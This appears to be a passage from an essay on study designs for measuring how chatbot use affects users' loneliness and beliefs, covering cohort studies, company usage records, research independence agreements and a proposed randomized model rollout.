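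Repeated surveys can help show whether chatbot use or the harm came first, but they don't settle the question. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults in four countries for a year. Increased social use of chatbots predicted increased loneliness, as measured by a single question about emotional isolation. But feeling less connected, on a broader measure of social connection, predicted later increases in chatbot use. A study of beliefs could have the same problem if its results for certainty and self-correction suggested opposite orders of events.

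In a social media study, Allcott and colleagues also analysed their data as if they had never run an experiment, both by comparing different users and by following the same users over time. The estimates were wrong in unpredictable directions, and some suggested harm where the experiment had found benefit, or the reverse. A small effect from a cohort is therefore not good evidence that chatbots change beliefs, though cohorts are still useful for harms too rare or too serious for a trial. Cohorts will also become harder to assemble as the number of adults who have never used a chatbot falls.

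### Getting the company's data

Most of these designs work better if the chatbot company helps. Its records show which model each person had, on which days and for how long, whereas people asked to recall last month's use often guess. Zhao and colleagues worked without company records. Their browser extension blocked AI websites only in Chrome, so they also checked each participant's list of recent ChatGPT conversations, which included those on other devices. Among people on the long break who finished the trial, 81% had complied fully.

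A company can combine conversation records with surveys, as OpenAI did for *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025). It ran automated classifiers on more than 3 million conversations without anyone reading them, and surveyed over 4,000 users. The study was about emotional attachment and well-being, but a company could use the same system to track how firmly users assert a claim and then ask them in a survey whether the claim is true.

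A company could suppress a result it dislikes. Meta's agreement with the academics in the Facebook and Instagram experiments offers a partial solution. The academics took no pay from Meta and had the final say on the analysis plan, the analysis and the text, and Meta could not block publication. An outside organisation collected the survey answers. But Meta sent the invitations, deactivated the accounts and supplied the usage records, so the academics still depended on it for much of their data.

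A chatbot company could recruit 4,000 consenting users for a study before its next update. A randomly chosen half would get the new model a month early, and an outside survey organisation would give everyone the same quiz before the other half were updated.
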